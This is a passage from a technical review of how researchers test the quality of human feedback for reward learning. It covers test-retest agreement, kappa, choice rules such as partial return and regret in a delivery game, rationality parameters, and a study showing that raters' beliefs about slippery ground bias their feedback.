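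$$\text{regret} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\big[R(\xi_e^{*}) - R(\hat\xi_e)\big]$$

Here $\xi_e^{*}$ is the best behaviour in test situation $e$ under the true reward, and $\hat\xi_e$ is the best under the learned one. Like correlation, regret evaluates the learned reward, so it reflects both people's errors and the algorithm's.

To test whether people can give the feedback a method needs, researchers need to check each answer against an assigned reward and report the share that pick the higher-reward option. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) did something close to this with ten experts, counting their mistakes against the task's true reward. Scoring each answer also shows which comparisons people get wrong. Studies of a delivery game, described in the next section, use an assigned reward to plot accuracy against the difference in reward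 between the options.

An assigned reward can also reveal what people overlook. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) point out in *Asking Smarter Questions* that people attend to some parts of a task at the expense of others. For example, someone teaching a robot to carry a knife may keep it clear of the stove but not of every person in the kitchen. In their user study, participants had a set of objectives to follow, and the robot learned a more accurate reward when it told them which ones to focus on in each comparison. If the researchers hadn't known the objectives, they couldn't have told whether a participant forgot one or didn't care about it.

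The main weakness of assigning participants a goal is that following an instruction differs from having a preference. An assigned goal stays fixed, so the study can't show whether people's own preferences drift over an hour. Participants also don't have to work out what they want, which people can get wrong. Basu and colleagues cite their earlier finding that people think they want a self-driving car to drive like them but actually prefer a more cautious one. Participants may do better than real raters because the goal is spelled out for them, or worse because they have to remember an unfamiliar goal and gain nothing by getting it right.

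Smith argued that laboratory findings carry over to places where similar conditions hold, and that only tests outside the laboratory can establish how far. By that standard, an assigned reward is a good model of a contractor applying a company's guidelines but a weaker model of a person training their own robot. Paying participants according to the assigned reward would give them a stake in it. But if the bonus grows with the reward of the chosen clip, people have little reason to look hard at pairs with similar rewards. A fixed bonus for each correct answer gives them the same incentive on every pair, which could change how accuracy depends on the difference in reward.

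### Letting people judge the result

Basu and colleagues compared two kinds of feedback from participants without knowing their true preferences, by training two cars for each participant and asking which one drove better. Ten students, all with at least a year's driving experience, gave feedback in a simulator. For one car, they answered 20 questions about which of two drives they preferred. For the other, the 20 questions also asked which feature, such as speed or distance to other cars, was most responsible for the preference. The researchers learned a reward function from each set of answers, then showed each participant both cars in ten new traffic situations and asked for a choice and some ratings.

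Participants chose the car trained with the extra question 74% of the time. They also rated it higher on whether it did what they wanted, drove as they expected, and balanced safety and efficiency, and on whether they would like to ride in it. The ratings matter because a participant choosing between two cars could be picking the better of two bad drivers. The 100 choices came from only ten people, so they provide less information than 100 independent choices would.

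This test measures the final behaviour, which is what a user cares about. But it doesn't show which of the 20 answers were mistakes, or whether any were. It also relies on the participant's judgement, which the study is supposed to be testing. A participant who can't see how close the car comes to the one beside it will miss this in both training and the final test.

It is important to test the trained system in new situations. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) told 15 participants to get a robot arm to a target while avoiding a block and staying low. Participants trained the arm once by demonstration alone and once with a demonstration and 15 comparisons. They then watched both results on a changed layout, and significantly more of them preferred the arm trained with comparisons. The arm trained by demonstration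 alone often didn't reach for the target. Sometimes it had learned to avoid the block so strongly that it stayed still when the block was closer. This fault might not have shown on the original layout. The study combined an assigned goal with people's own verdicts, so a participant's rating of whether the robot "did what I wanted" depended partly on how they understood the instructions.

### Predicting answers held back from training

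Researchers can also check feedback for consistency by fitting the reward model to most of a set of comparisons and counting how often it correctly predicts the rest. This doesn't require knowing the person's true preferences or training a robot, and it is easy enough to repeat after every batch of labels.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied whether people like chat assistants to draw on stored facts about them. Participants gathered questions and personal details from their own ChatGPT accounts. They compared two answers to each question, one written with access to those details and one without. A reward model trained on some participants' choices correctly predicted 72.8% of other participants' choices. A language model asked to judge which answer each person would prefer got 59.6%, close to the score for always guessing the more common choice.

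The meaning of such a figure depends on which data the researchers held out. Holding out some of one person's answers tests whether that person's choices follow a pattern, while holding out whole people, as this study did, tests whether different people's choices follow the same pattern. The researchers also excluded ties and slight preferences, so the 72.8% covers only 291 pairs in which the participant called one answer much better.

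If a reward model predicts people's answers on held-back pairs poorly, the answers may be random, or the model may lack the features that people responded to. If it predicts them well, the answers are consistent, but they may be consistently wrong, since a model that has learned a rater's repeated mistakes will predict those too. The held-back pairs also resemble the training pairs, so the score can be high even when the trained system performs badly, as happened in the experiment of Xu and colleagues.

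Researchers can also estimate the rationality parameter from held-back answers if they first estimate the person's reward function from other data, as Basu and colleagues did in a small pilot. They got 1.6 for plain comparisons and 5.65 for comparisons with the question about features. If two drives differed by one point of reward, a person would choose the better one 83% of the time at the first value and more than 99% at the second. But the program also chose different pairs in the two conditions, and the pairs for the feature question differed in only a few respects, which may have made them easier to compare. Any error in the estimated reward function would also affect both results.

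### Asking the same question twice

Test-retest agreement is the share of questions that a rater answers the same way on a second occasion. Suppose that a rater has a settled preference on every pair and that each answer matches it with probability $p$. Two answers agree if both match the preference or both miss it, so if errors are independent, the agreement $a$ is

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

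If a rater repeats 80% of their answers, $p = (1 + \sqrt{0.6})/2 \approx 0.89$, so each answer is about 89% reliable. This is higher than the repeat rate because an error in either answer can cause a mismatch.

The equation can't detect a consistent bias. A rater who always prefers the longer answer will agree with themselves 100% of the time, whatever they would want on reflection. The equation also has a second solution, $1-p$, so 80% agreement is equally consistent with a rater who is right 89% of the time and one who is wrong 89% of the time.

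When a rater judges the same pair twice, the two answers may not be independent. The rater may remember their first answer and repeat it, which raises agreement, or really change their mind, which lowers it. Researchers should also swap the left and right options on the second showing, so that a rater who always presses the left key never agrees with themselves, instead of agreeing perfectly.

The formula also assumes that every question is equally hard. Suppose half the pairs are obvious and the rater answers the other half by coin toss. Agreement is then 75%, and the formula gives a reliability of 85%, but on average only 75% of the answers are correct. Mixed difficulty always raises the estimate, so 89% is best read as an upper limit.

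In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged 75 pairs of answers a second time after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 73.9% for the 46 pairs where they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% for the 29 where they had called it slightly better. The researchers therefore tested their reward model only on the strong preferences, but with so few comparisons the difference could easily be chance.

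The retest also helps interpret the reward model's 72.8%. If people repeat their strong choices 73.9% of the time, the formula gives each choice a reliability of about 85%, which is the most that even a perfect reward model could match. If some pairs are much harder than others, that limit could be as low as 73.9%. The reward model may therefore be almost as good as the answers allow, or about 12 points short. These figures are rough because the agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 85%, and because the study counted a switch to "about the same" as a disagreement, while the formula covers only two-way choices.

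Because retests are rare, researchers also look for signs of instability in existing data. For instance, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) uses a measure of annotators' inconsistency to check whether their recorded answers reflect their preferences.

### Comparing raters with each other

Studies often report how often two raters give the same answer. Raw agreement can mislead because two people who answer carelessly will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, on the same scale as Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance, 1 for complete agreement):

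$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each answer.

Suppose two raters judge 100 pairs and agree on 80. If each picks A half the time, chance agreement is $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$, and kappa is $(0.8 - 0.5)/0.5 = 0.6$. Now suppose each picks A 90% of the time. Chance agreement is $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, and kappa is $(0.8 - 0.82)/0.18$, or about −0.11. Raw agreement is still 80%, but the raters each picked B ten times and never for the same pair.

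Kappa is hard to interpret when almost every answer is the same. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for how assistants use remembered preferences, reports a check in which one annotator accepted all 200 pairs and another accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but kappa was 0. The data contained too few rejections to show whether the annotators could agree on one, so the kappa of 0 is not evidence that they were guessing.

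Ordinary comparisons can avoid this problem. If researchers randomise which option appears as A, each rater should pick it about half the time, and kappa is roughly $2p_o - 1$, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement. The 73% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors would correspond to a kappa of about 0.46. *Aligning Audio Captions with Human Preferences* (2025) reports values from 0.41 to 0.45 for people comparing descriptions of sounds and calls this acceptable. It uses Fleiss' kappa, the version for more than two raters.

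Whether disagreement between raters is acceptable depends on how much of it comes from carelessness and how much from taste. Asking each rater the same questions again helps to separate the two. If two raters share the same preferences and make independent errors at the same rate, each should agree with the other as often as with themselves. Suppose that each rater repeats 80% of their own answers but the two agree on only 73%. The seven-point gap suggests that they differ in some real way, such as in their taste or how they read the instructions. If they repeat only 73% of their own answers, carelessness or hard questions could account for all of the disagreement.

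Agreement between raters therefore bears mainly on whether one reward model can serve a whole group. For the five feedback premises, the other measures are more useful:

| Feedback premise | Measures that can refute it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Raters see and understand what matters | Assigned reward, scored answer by answer | People who know the goal often choose the worse option, even when the gap is large |
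| Choices follow the assumed rule | Assigned reward, with pairs of known gap; prediction of held-back answers | Accuracy doesn't rise with the gap; a reward model that has the relevant features still predicts poorly |
| Preferences are stable | Test-retest agreement after short and long intervals | Agreement is low, or falls as the interval grows |
| Raters can give enough labels | Prediction of held-back answers as labels accumulate; choice between trained behaviours | Prediction is still improving when raters run out of time; people reject the behaviour that their own labels produced |
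| All of this holds once the system is good | Assigned reward and test-retest agreement on clips from late in training; choice between trained behaviours | Scores that were high for early clips fall sharply for late ones |

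## Do people's comparisons follow the rule the algorithm assumes?

The Bradley-Terry model converts the difference between two clips' scores into the probability that a rater prefers one of them, but it doesn't specify how the rater scores a clip. Christiano and colleagues summed the rewards within each clip, and according to *SP3O* (2026), most methods still do. Someone watching a van drive may also care where it ends up or whether it made sensible decisions. If so, a reward model that assumes a plain sum will misrepresent their choices.

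### Three ways to score a clip

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) compares three such numbers, using a game where a van makes a delivery by moving around a grid one cell at a time. Each move subtracts 1 point, driving over a coin adds 1, and reaching the destination adds 50 and ends the game. Coins stay in place, so the van can drive over the same one again.

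Two of the numbers depend on what could happen after the clip. The value of a position, $V^*(s)$, is the total reward that the van can expect from there if it drives perfectly. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total it can expect if it makes the move $a$ first and drives perfectly afterwards. For a clip of $n$ moves that starts at $s_0$ and ends at $s_n$, with reward $r_t$ for each move:

$$\text{partial return} = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t$$

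$$\text{regret} = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

$$\text{change in expected return} = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t + V^*(s_n) - V^*(s_0)$$

Partial return counts only what the van collected during the clip. Regret adds up how much worse each decision was than the best one available at that point, so it is zero for a clip of perfect driving and higher for any other clip. Change in expected return measures how much better or worse the van's prospects became over the clip, including what it collected on the way.

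Suppose the van starts six moves from the destination, with two coins on the road behind it. In clip A, it spends three moves going back and forth over the coins and finishes seven moves from the destination. In clip B, it drives three moves straight towards the destination.

| | Clip A: coins | Clip B: towards the destination |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | −3 |
| Value of the starting position | 44 | 44 |
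| Value of the final position | 43 | 47 |
| Regret | 44 − (0 + 43) = 1 | 44 − (−3 + 47) = 0 |
| Change in expected return | −1 | 0 |

With a rationality parameter of 1, a rater who goes by partial return picks the coin-collecting van 95% of the time, while one who goes by regret picks the other van 73% of the time.

In this game, regret and change in expected return are the same number with opposite signs, because every move has a certain result. They differ when luck is involved. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a gamble that wins 11 points or loses 10 with equal probability, and a safe move that earns nothing. Gambling gains half a point on average, so it is the right decision. A clip in which the van gambles and loses therefore has a regret of 0, while the safe clip has a regret of 0.5. But the change in expected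 return is −10.5 for the losing gamble and only −0.5 for the safe move. Raters who judge the decision would therefore prefer the opposite clip from raters who judge the outcome.

Regret also assumes that the van drives perfectly after the clip ends. Clip A loses only one point because the van could turn round immediately, but a viewer may doubt that it will. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) proposes a rule called bootstrapped return, which adds the reward the rater expects after the clip to the partial return. Someone who expects the van to circle over the coins forever would give clip A a total of 0 and clip B a total of 44. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same formula for raters who value a clip partly for what it leads to. Raters' choices then depend on their forecasts as well as their goals, though *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* argues that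 an algorithm can still recover the goals. *SP3O* objects that regret requires raters to know how the whole environment works, and proposes a rule between regret and partial return.

These differences mostly disappear when a chat assistant gives a single answer, because most methods treat the whole answer as one step. They return when a rater judges part of a longer process. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge an unfinished piece of reasoning by how they expect it to continue.

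### How a study tells the rules apart

Researchers can calculate all three numbers for any clip if they give participants an assigned reward. They then compare the rules in four steps:

1. They teach participants the game and its points.
2. They show pairs of clips and record which one each participant picks.
3. For each rule, they calculate the probability that it gave to the choice the participant actually made.
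4. They multiply these probabilities together. The product is the likelihood of the choices under that rule, and the rule with the higher likelihood fits better.

Suppose a participant picks clip B. That choice had a probability of 4.7% under partial return and 73% under regret, so this one answer favours regret by about 15 to 1. Multiplying the probabilities of hundreds of choices gives a tiny number, so researchers usually report the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of $-\ln P$ over all choices. A lower loss means a better fit. For this one choice, the loss is 3.05 under partial return and 0.31 under regret.

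The loss depends on the rationality parameter, and the best value for one rule may be a poor value for another, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried a range of values and kept the best one for each rule. Giving each clip a probability of one half results in a loss of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, so a rule whose best loss is close to 0.69 predicts choices little better than chance. The researchers also used a simpler measure that doesn't assume Bradley-Terry choices, which is the share of choices in which the participant picked the clip that the rule scores higher.

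*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) notes that regret and partial return make identical predictions when two clips start in the same place, run to the end of the task and involve no randomness. A study that shows only such clips can't distinguish the two rules. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this equivalence by having its simulated labellers compare complete runs, because labels based on the partial return of short clips don't match people's judgements.

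### What people do without any prompting

The first such evidence came from Knox and colleagues, who taught the delivery game to people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. In the full game, players also lose 2 points per move on brick roads, an extra point at roadblocks, and 50 points for hitting a sheep, which ends the game. Regret predicted people's choices better than partial return did, and learning with the regret rule also produced driving that fitted their preferences better.

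The control groups in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' experiments, which the researchers didn't steer towards any rule, add to this evidence. In the four experiments without luck, people in these groups picked the clip with the higher partial return 49%, 54%, 55% and 60% of the time, not much better than chance. They picked the clip with the lower regret 56%, 69%, 70% and 73% of the time. In all but the first of these experiments, the lessons had displayed a running "score so far", which is the partial return, so any influence the lessons had probably favoured it.

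People still went against regret in more than a quarter of their choices. The researchers designed the game to make bad driving easy to see and the best route hard to work out, so people may have wanted to follow regret but miscalculated it. Largely the same team proposed the regret rule and ran both studies, which used small grids where anyone can see the whole map. The evidence against partial return in short clips is fairly strong in this game, but regret might not outperform partial return by as much on a walking robot.

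*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* examines what happens when people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by partial return. The reward model then learns how much each move loses compared with the best one, and the algorithm treats this as the reward. In the example above, every move towards the destination would get 0 and the first move away from it would get −1. An agent trained on these numbers can still drive well, because the best moves always score highest. But the numbers depend on which moves are best on that map, so they would mislead the agent if the destination changed.

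### Can people learn to follow the rule?

Researchers usually respond to such a mismatch by looking for a better rule. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead tried three ways of making people's choices fit the rule.

The first intervention displayed a number beside each clip, either its "score" (partial return) or its "opportunity cost" (regret). Participants were not told to use it. Displaying the number requires knowing the true reward function, so the intervention only tested whether people could be influenced at all.

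The second was training. One group learned to work out the "score so far", and another the "biggest possible final score", which is what the van has collected plus the most it could still collect. Both clips in a pair began in the same place, so this total ranks them exactly as regret does. Participants practised on example pairs with feedback, then judged 50 new pairs. The question also changed, for example to "which path has the highest score so far?" In a follow-up experiment, people had the same lessons in the delivery game but were tested on a different game, in which a spaceship travels to Earth and the points are different.

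The third intervention changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", meant to encourage comparisons by partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?", meant to encourage comparisons by regret. In a version of the game with tunnels that send the van to a random place, some participants answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?", meant to encourage comparisons by change in expected return.

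The table's third column gives the number of participants in the intervention and control groups. The fourth gives the share of choices that fit the target rule, first without the intervention and then with it. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference ($p < 0.05$). The last column compares the reward functions learned from the two sets of choices.

| Intervention | Target rule | Participants | Choices that fit the rule | Learned reward |
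|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% → 75.3%* | Better |
| Showing the number | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% → 75.8%* | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% → 75.5%* | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% → 75.4%* | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% → 86.3%* | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% → 72.6% | Better |
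| New question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% → 65.2%* | Better |
| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% → 68.7% | Better |
| New question, with tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% → 69.4% | Better |
| New question, with tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% → 61.2% | Mixed |

The researchers compared these shares with Fisher's exact test, which calculates how likely such a difference in proportions would be by chance. They also compared the likelihoods of the choices, using a Mann-Whitney test for the first intervention, where each group saw different pairs, and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test for the others, where every group saw the same pairs. The results for shares and likelihoods mostly agreed.

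To judge the learned rewards, they divided each set of choices into equal parts, learned a reward function from each part, and found the best driving under it. They then counted how often this driving was nearly perfect, meaning at least 0.9 on a scale where 0 is random driving and 1 is the best possible. They compared the results by looking at graphs, without a statistical test, so the last column is weaker evidence than the fourth.

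### Why following the rule did not always help

People trained to use partial return followed it much more closely, yet the learned reward got worse because of a weakness in partial return that Knox and colleagues had identified. Adding the same constant to every move's reward doesn't change any comparison between clips of equal length, so the algorithm can't learn from those comparisons which version of the reward people have in mind. If every move in the delivery game earned +1 instead of −1, two three-move clips would each gain 6 points and the difference between them would stay the same. But the best strategy would change, because the van would now earn points by driving around forever instead of arriving.

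Regret doesn't have this problem, because moving the van towards the destination stops being the best decision as soon as driving around earns more reward. Knox and colleagues proved that with unlimited comparisons, regret-based choices always identify the best decisions, because only perfect clips have zero regret and so the top-ranked clips show those decisions.

Comparisons in which one clip ends early can fix the problem for partial return, because a two-move clip gains less from the added constant than a three-move clip. In the training experiment, the researchers generated most clips from random moves, and only 72 of the 500 pairs had a clip that ended early. When they added 50 pairs, labeled by a program, in which one van reached the destination early, the partial-return method learned good driving more often. A method can therefore fail even when raters behave exactly as it assumes,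 if the comparisons don't give it the information it needs.

The researchers collected pairs with an early ending in a separate round. By their counts, these pairs made up 46% of the labels from people who saw partial return and 21% of the control group's. Some of the better learning from the partial-return group's labels may therefore have come from these pairs and not from the display.

### Why regret training did not carry over

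Training in partial return carried over to the spaceship game, but training in regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game tired people out. On a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult), the regret group rated staying focused at 2.4 on average, compared with 1.2 for the partial-return group. The regret group rated their skill at the calculation at 4.6 out of 7, compared with 6.0 for the partial-return group.

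These differences were statistically significant, but 2.4 is still close to "very easy". The simpler explanation, which the researchers also mention, is that people had little room to improve. The control group already followed regret 73% of the time, and even people who had just learned the calculation in the original game, or who could see the answer on the screen, reached only about 75%. The learned reward in the new game also improved after regret training, but people's choices hadn't moved towards the rule, so better rule-following probably doesn't explain the improvement, which may be chance.

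Rewording the question had smaller effects. Asking about immediate outcomes moved people towards partial return, but asking about decision-making had no measurable effect, and in the tunnel game slightly fewer choices fitted regret. The "start with" question was meant to encourage a different rule, but it significantly increased how well regret predicted people's choices. The researchers had picked the wordings for the game without luck by voting among themselves. Experts' guesses about how people will read a question are evidently unreliable, so a study should test its wording first.

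### How far to trust the figures

The tests treat every choice as independent, although in most of the experiments each group's 500 or so choices came from only ten people. The effects of more than 20 percentage points would probably remain statistically significant in a test that accounted for this, but the smaller ones might not.

The researchers also removed many participants, either for scoring too low on a quiz about the game or for preferring a clip that ended with the van hitting a sheep. They removed 33 of 60 people from the question experiment. In the training experiment, they removed 9 of 19 from the control group, 9 of 19 from the partial-return group, and only 1 of 11 from the regret group. These removals meant that the groups they analysed were no longer random. The regret group may have included weaker players who would have failed the quiz in another group, or the regret lessons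 may have taught the game better.

The lessons may have taught people the game's points more thoroughly instead of teaching them to follow a rule. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that better knowledge of the points should make choices fit both rules better, but the choices of people trained in partial return fit regret worse than the control group's did. This reply is convincing for the partial-return training but less so for the regret training, because the choices of people trained in regret fit partial return slightly better than the control group's did.

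### Did the study test the method or change the people?

Preference-learning methods assume that raters' choices follow a particular rule. If researchers train people until their choices follow it, critics could say the study shows only that people can follow instructions. The control groups had already tested whether people follow the rule without such training, and their choices fit the partial return rule poorly.

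Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they don't try to change what people want. They say a person has a reward function and a way of turning it into choices, and that training changes only the way of choosing. OpenAI's contractors, who also learned how to judge before they labelled anything, are a reasonable precedent. Training is a legitimate part of a method as long as the people who use the method later are trained too. The evidence then supports the method with its training, but not using the same algorithm on the choices of untrained people.

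The claim that training doesn't change what people want is harder to accept, because the experiments couldn't test it. All the participants worked from an assigned reward, so they had no preferences of their own that training could change. The assigned reward also let them answer "which path has the highest score so far?" by adding up known points. A person teaching a robot to clean their own kitchen would have to work out how much each moment of a clip is worth to them.

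After the training experiment, the researchers asked participants how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The regret group averaged 6.3 and the partial-return group 4.2. Many people in the partial-return group were therefore picking clips they didn't think were better. This does no harm if the algorithm treats their answers as judgments about the score, but a rater who forgot the rule halfway through would start answering a different question.

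Researchers could use complete runs to check whether training people to use a comparison rule also changes what they want. Partial return and regret agree on runs that start in the same place and finish the task without luck, so learning either rule should not change how people compare them. Researchers could ask people with preferences of their own to compare some complete runs, then train half of them to use one of the rules, collect comparisons of short clips from everyone, and learn a reward function for each person. If training doesn't change what people want, the trained group's learned rewards should predict their earlier choices between complete runs at least as well as the control group's do. If the trained group's choices between complete runs change after training and the control group's do not, the training has changed either what people want or how well they understand the task.

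### A separate rationality parameter for each kind of feedback

The rules above differ in what they assume people add up. Even with the right rule, a method needs a value for how closely people follow it, called the rationality parameter. This value may depend on the kind of feedback. For example, steering a van through a maze in real time is harder than saying which of two routes is better. Ghosal and colleagues therefore estimated the parameter separately for each kind of feedback.

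They asked calibration questions under an assigned reward and chose the value of $\beta$ that makes the answers most likely, as in the comparison of rules. For example, if the two options always differ by one point and someone picks the better one in eight out of ten comparisons, the best estimate solves $1/(1+e^{-\beta}) = 0.8$, which gives $\beta = \ln 4$, or about 1.4. The same person's $\beta$ might be much lower for demonstrations.

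Seven people in the user study saw grids of coloured tiles, where each colour was worth some number of points, and gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The researchers made the demonstrations hard on purpose. The marker moved six times a second and kept sliding in its last direction if the player didn't press a key. For comparisons, people had unlimited time, and the screen showed how many steps each path had spent on each colour. For each reward function, the researchers estimated $\beta$ from the other four and then tried to recover that one.

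Estimating $\beta$ improved the reward learned from demonstrations ($p = 0.02$) but made no significant difference for comparisons ($p = 0.34$), which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most clearly when the program could choose which kind of feedback to request ($p = 0.0001$). With $\beta$ set to 1 for every kind of feedback, the program overestimates how much it can learn from clumsy demonstrations and keeps requesting them. In simulations, demonstrations were the most informative feedback from a highly rational person, but comparisons were better from an error-prone one, because a comparison has only two options and leaves less room for a useless answer.

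These results have limits beyond the small sample. The statistical tests treated 35 trials, five from each person, as independent. In simulations, the estimated $\beta$ helped with people who were short-sighted or who fixated on the most intense moments, but not with people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. Ghosal and colleagues also say the method requires researchers to "incept" a reward function into someone's head, which may be difficult outside a laboratory. They leave open how to estimate $\beta$ without this step.

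Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later used the same idea when they fitted a separate scale for each rule, though for a whole group rather than for each kind of feedback. Their results also show that estimating $\beta$ can't always correct for assuming the wrong rule. Suppose that people choose between clips like A and B by regret and pick B 73% of the time, while the method assumes partial return, which scores A higher. The method can't use a negative $\beta$, so the best value it can find is zero. It would then treat the answers as coin tosses and learn nothing from them, even though people clearly preferred B.

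## Do people see and understand enough to judge correctly?

A rater can follow the assumed rule of choice perfectly and still mislead a preference-learning method by being wrong about the facts. To judge a route, a rater has to know what tends to happen along it. The algorithm predicts this with its own model of the environment and assumes that the rater has the same model. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, call this the matched-dynamics assumption, where "dynamics" means how the environment responds to actions, such as whether a walker slips on ice. They note that many methods make the assumption without acknowledging it.

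Their example is a rater who avoids a safe shortcut because they wrongly think it is dangerous. Suppose each step subtracts 1 point, reaching the goal adds 10, and falling into a hole subtracts 100. The short route takes 11 steps and passes five tiles that border a hole. The long route takes 15 steps and stays clear of the holes. On firm ground, the short route scores −1 and the long one −5. Now suppose the rater thinks the ground is icy and each of the five tiles carries a one-in-three chance of sliding into the hole. If that were true, a walker would survive the short route only $(2/3)^5$, or 13%, of the time, so the rater sensibly picks the long one.

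In the algorithm's model, the ground is firm, so this person keeps choosing a route that is 4 points worse. The algorithm can fit these choices only by changing the reward, perhaps to one that favors long walks or penalizes tiles near holes even when they are safe. An agent trained on either reward would keep avoiding the shortcut. Consistency checks don't reveal the problem, because the rater would give the same answer on a retest and a reward model could predict their other choices well.

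### The cliff-walking study

Shaheen and colleagues tested whether beliefs about the environment change people's feedback. Their 211 participants planned routes for a character called Elfie, who had to cross a 6-by-12 grid of tiles to reach a cookie without falling into a hole. Everyone had the same goal, and the researchers varied only what people believed about the ground.

1. Participants saw pictures of dry grass and of ice. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to play on one or the other.
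2. Participants rated, from 1 to 5, how likely Elfie was to slip on a plan that ran beside the holes and on one that kept away from them. They also drew some routes of their own. These answers recorded their starting beliefs and habits.
3. The researchers randomly gave each person one of two messages. One described the tiles as stable and the edges as completely safe. The other described the tiles as extremely slippery and sloping towards the cliffs. Both added that tiles away from the edges were always safe.
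4. Participants rated the chance of slipping again.
5. They gave three types of feedback in random order, on five maps each. They chose between two routes, dragged points on a planned route to correct it, or placed up to five obstacles that interrupted Elfie's plan and made her plan again from there.

Participants never saw Elfie walk any of these routes. If they had watched her pass an edge safely, they would have learned something about the ground, and the researchers would have lost control of the belief they were trying to vary.

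To score the feedback, the researchers calculated the best route on each map twice, once for stable ground and once for ground where tiles beside a hole had a one-in-three chance of slipping. They measured how close each person's routes came to each of these best routes. A higher score meant more cautious feedback.

They used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the message's effect on the feedback passed through people's belief about slipping. Let $a$ be how much the message changed the rated risk of slipping, and $b$ be how much the feedback changed with the rated risk among people who had read the same message. The product $a \times b$ is the indirect effect, the part that passes through the belief. The rest is the direct effect.

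The table gives the effect, in standard deviations, of reading the "stable" message instead of the "slippery" one. A value of −1 means a drop as large as the typical spread between participants.

| | Grass | Ice |
|---|---|---|
| Message → rated risk of slipping ($a$) | −1.33 | −0.92 |
| Rated risk → cautious feedback ($b$) | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Indirect effect ($a \times b$), with 95% interval | −0.59 (−0.92 to −0.29) | −0.33 (−0.55 to −0.15) |
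| Direct effect of the message | −0.48 | −0.66 |

Neither interval for the indirect effect includes zero, and the average over the two landscapes was −0.46 (−0.65 to −0.28). People who read that the ground was stable thought slipping was less likely, and people who thought slipping was less likely gave feedback that favoured routes along the edge.

The type of feedback did not significantly change the belief's effect or the message's direct effect. Shaheen and colleagues conclude that switching from comparisons to another type of feedback, such as corrections, would not protect a method from raters' misconceptions. That seems right in principle, since a person who fears the edge will fear it in every task. The statistical support is weaker, because each landscape had only about half of the participants and the study could have missed moderate differences between feedback types.

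### Did participants believe the message or just go along with it?

The direct effect is large. The direct and indirect effects total about one standard deviation on both landscapes. The measured belief accounts for roughly 56% of that total on grass and 33% on ice, and something other than the rated risk accounts for the rest.

The measurement may be part of the explanation. The researchers measured each person's belief with a single rating on a five-point scale. If that rating is rough, some of the belief's influence will show up as a direct effect.

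Participants may also have been complying with what they thought the researchers wanted. The slippery message opened with "BE CAREFUL!" and the stable one with "Relax". Shaheen and colleagues tried to limit this by describing the ground and never mentioning which route to choose, but a warning in capital letters is a fairly strong hint. Compliance could also inflate the indirect effect. A compliant participant will rate the edge as dangerous because the message has just called it dangerous, then pick the long route to match, which would appear in the analysis as an effect of belief.

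The researchers randomised the message but not the belief, so the experiment tests whether the message changes belief, but the link from belief to feedback is a correlation among people who read the same message. Cautious people may both expect more slipping and prefer safer routes. The ratings participants gave before the message help to adjust for this, though probably not completely. Shaheen and colleagues also mention that planning a route over dangerous ground may be harder, which could change people's answers for a different reason.

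The sample was narrow. About 97% of participants had ties to Arizona State University, 81% were undergraduates, and the average age was 20. Two-thirds came from university participant pools and earned course credit, and such participants may be more willing than most to follow an experimenter's cues. Like ordinary raters, though, most participants (71%) had little familiarity with AI.

Two limits matter more for preference learning. The messages were blunt and opposite, while real misconceptions are likely to be smaller and harder to spot, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to how much damage misconceptions do in practice. The researchers also didn't fit a reward function to the feedback. They showed that beliefs shift people's answers, but they relied on theory and earlier work for the claim that an algorithm would then learn the wrong goal. They cite a 2020 paper by Gong and Zhang,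 which found that ignoring false beliefs can lead a method to infer the opposite of what a person wants.

Shaheen and colleagues doubt that watching the agent always corrects raters' beliefs, because a cautious person can stop the agent before it tries the shortcut and so never find out that the shortcut was safe.

### Beliefs about what the agent can do

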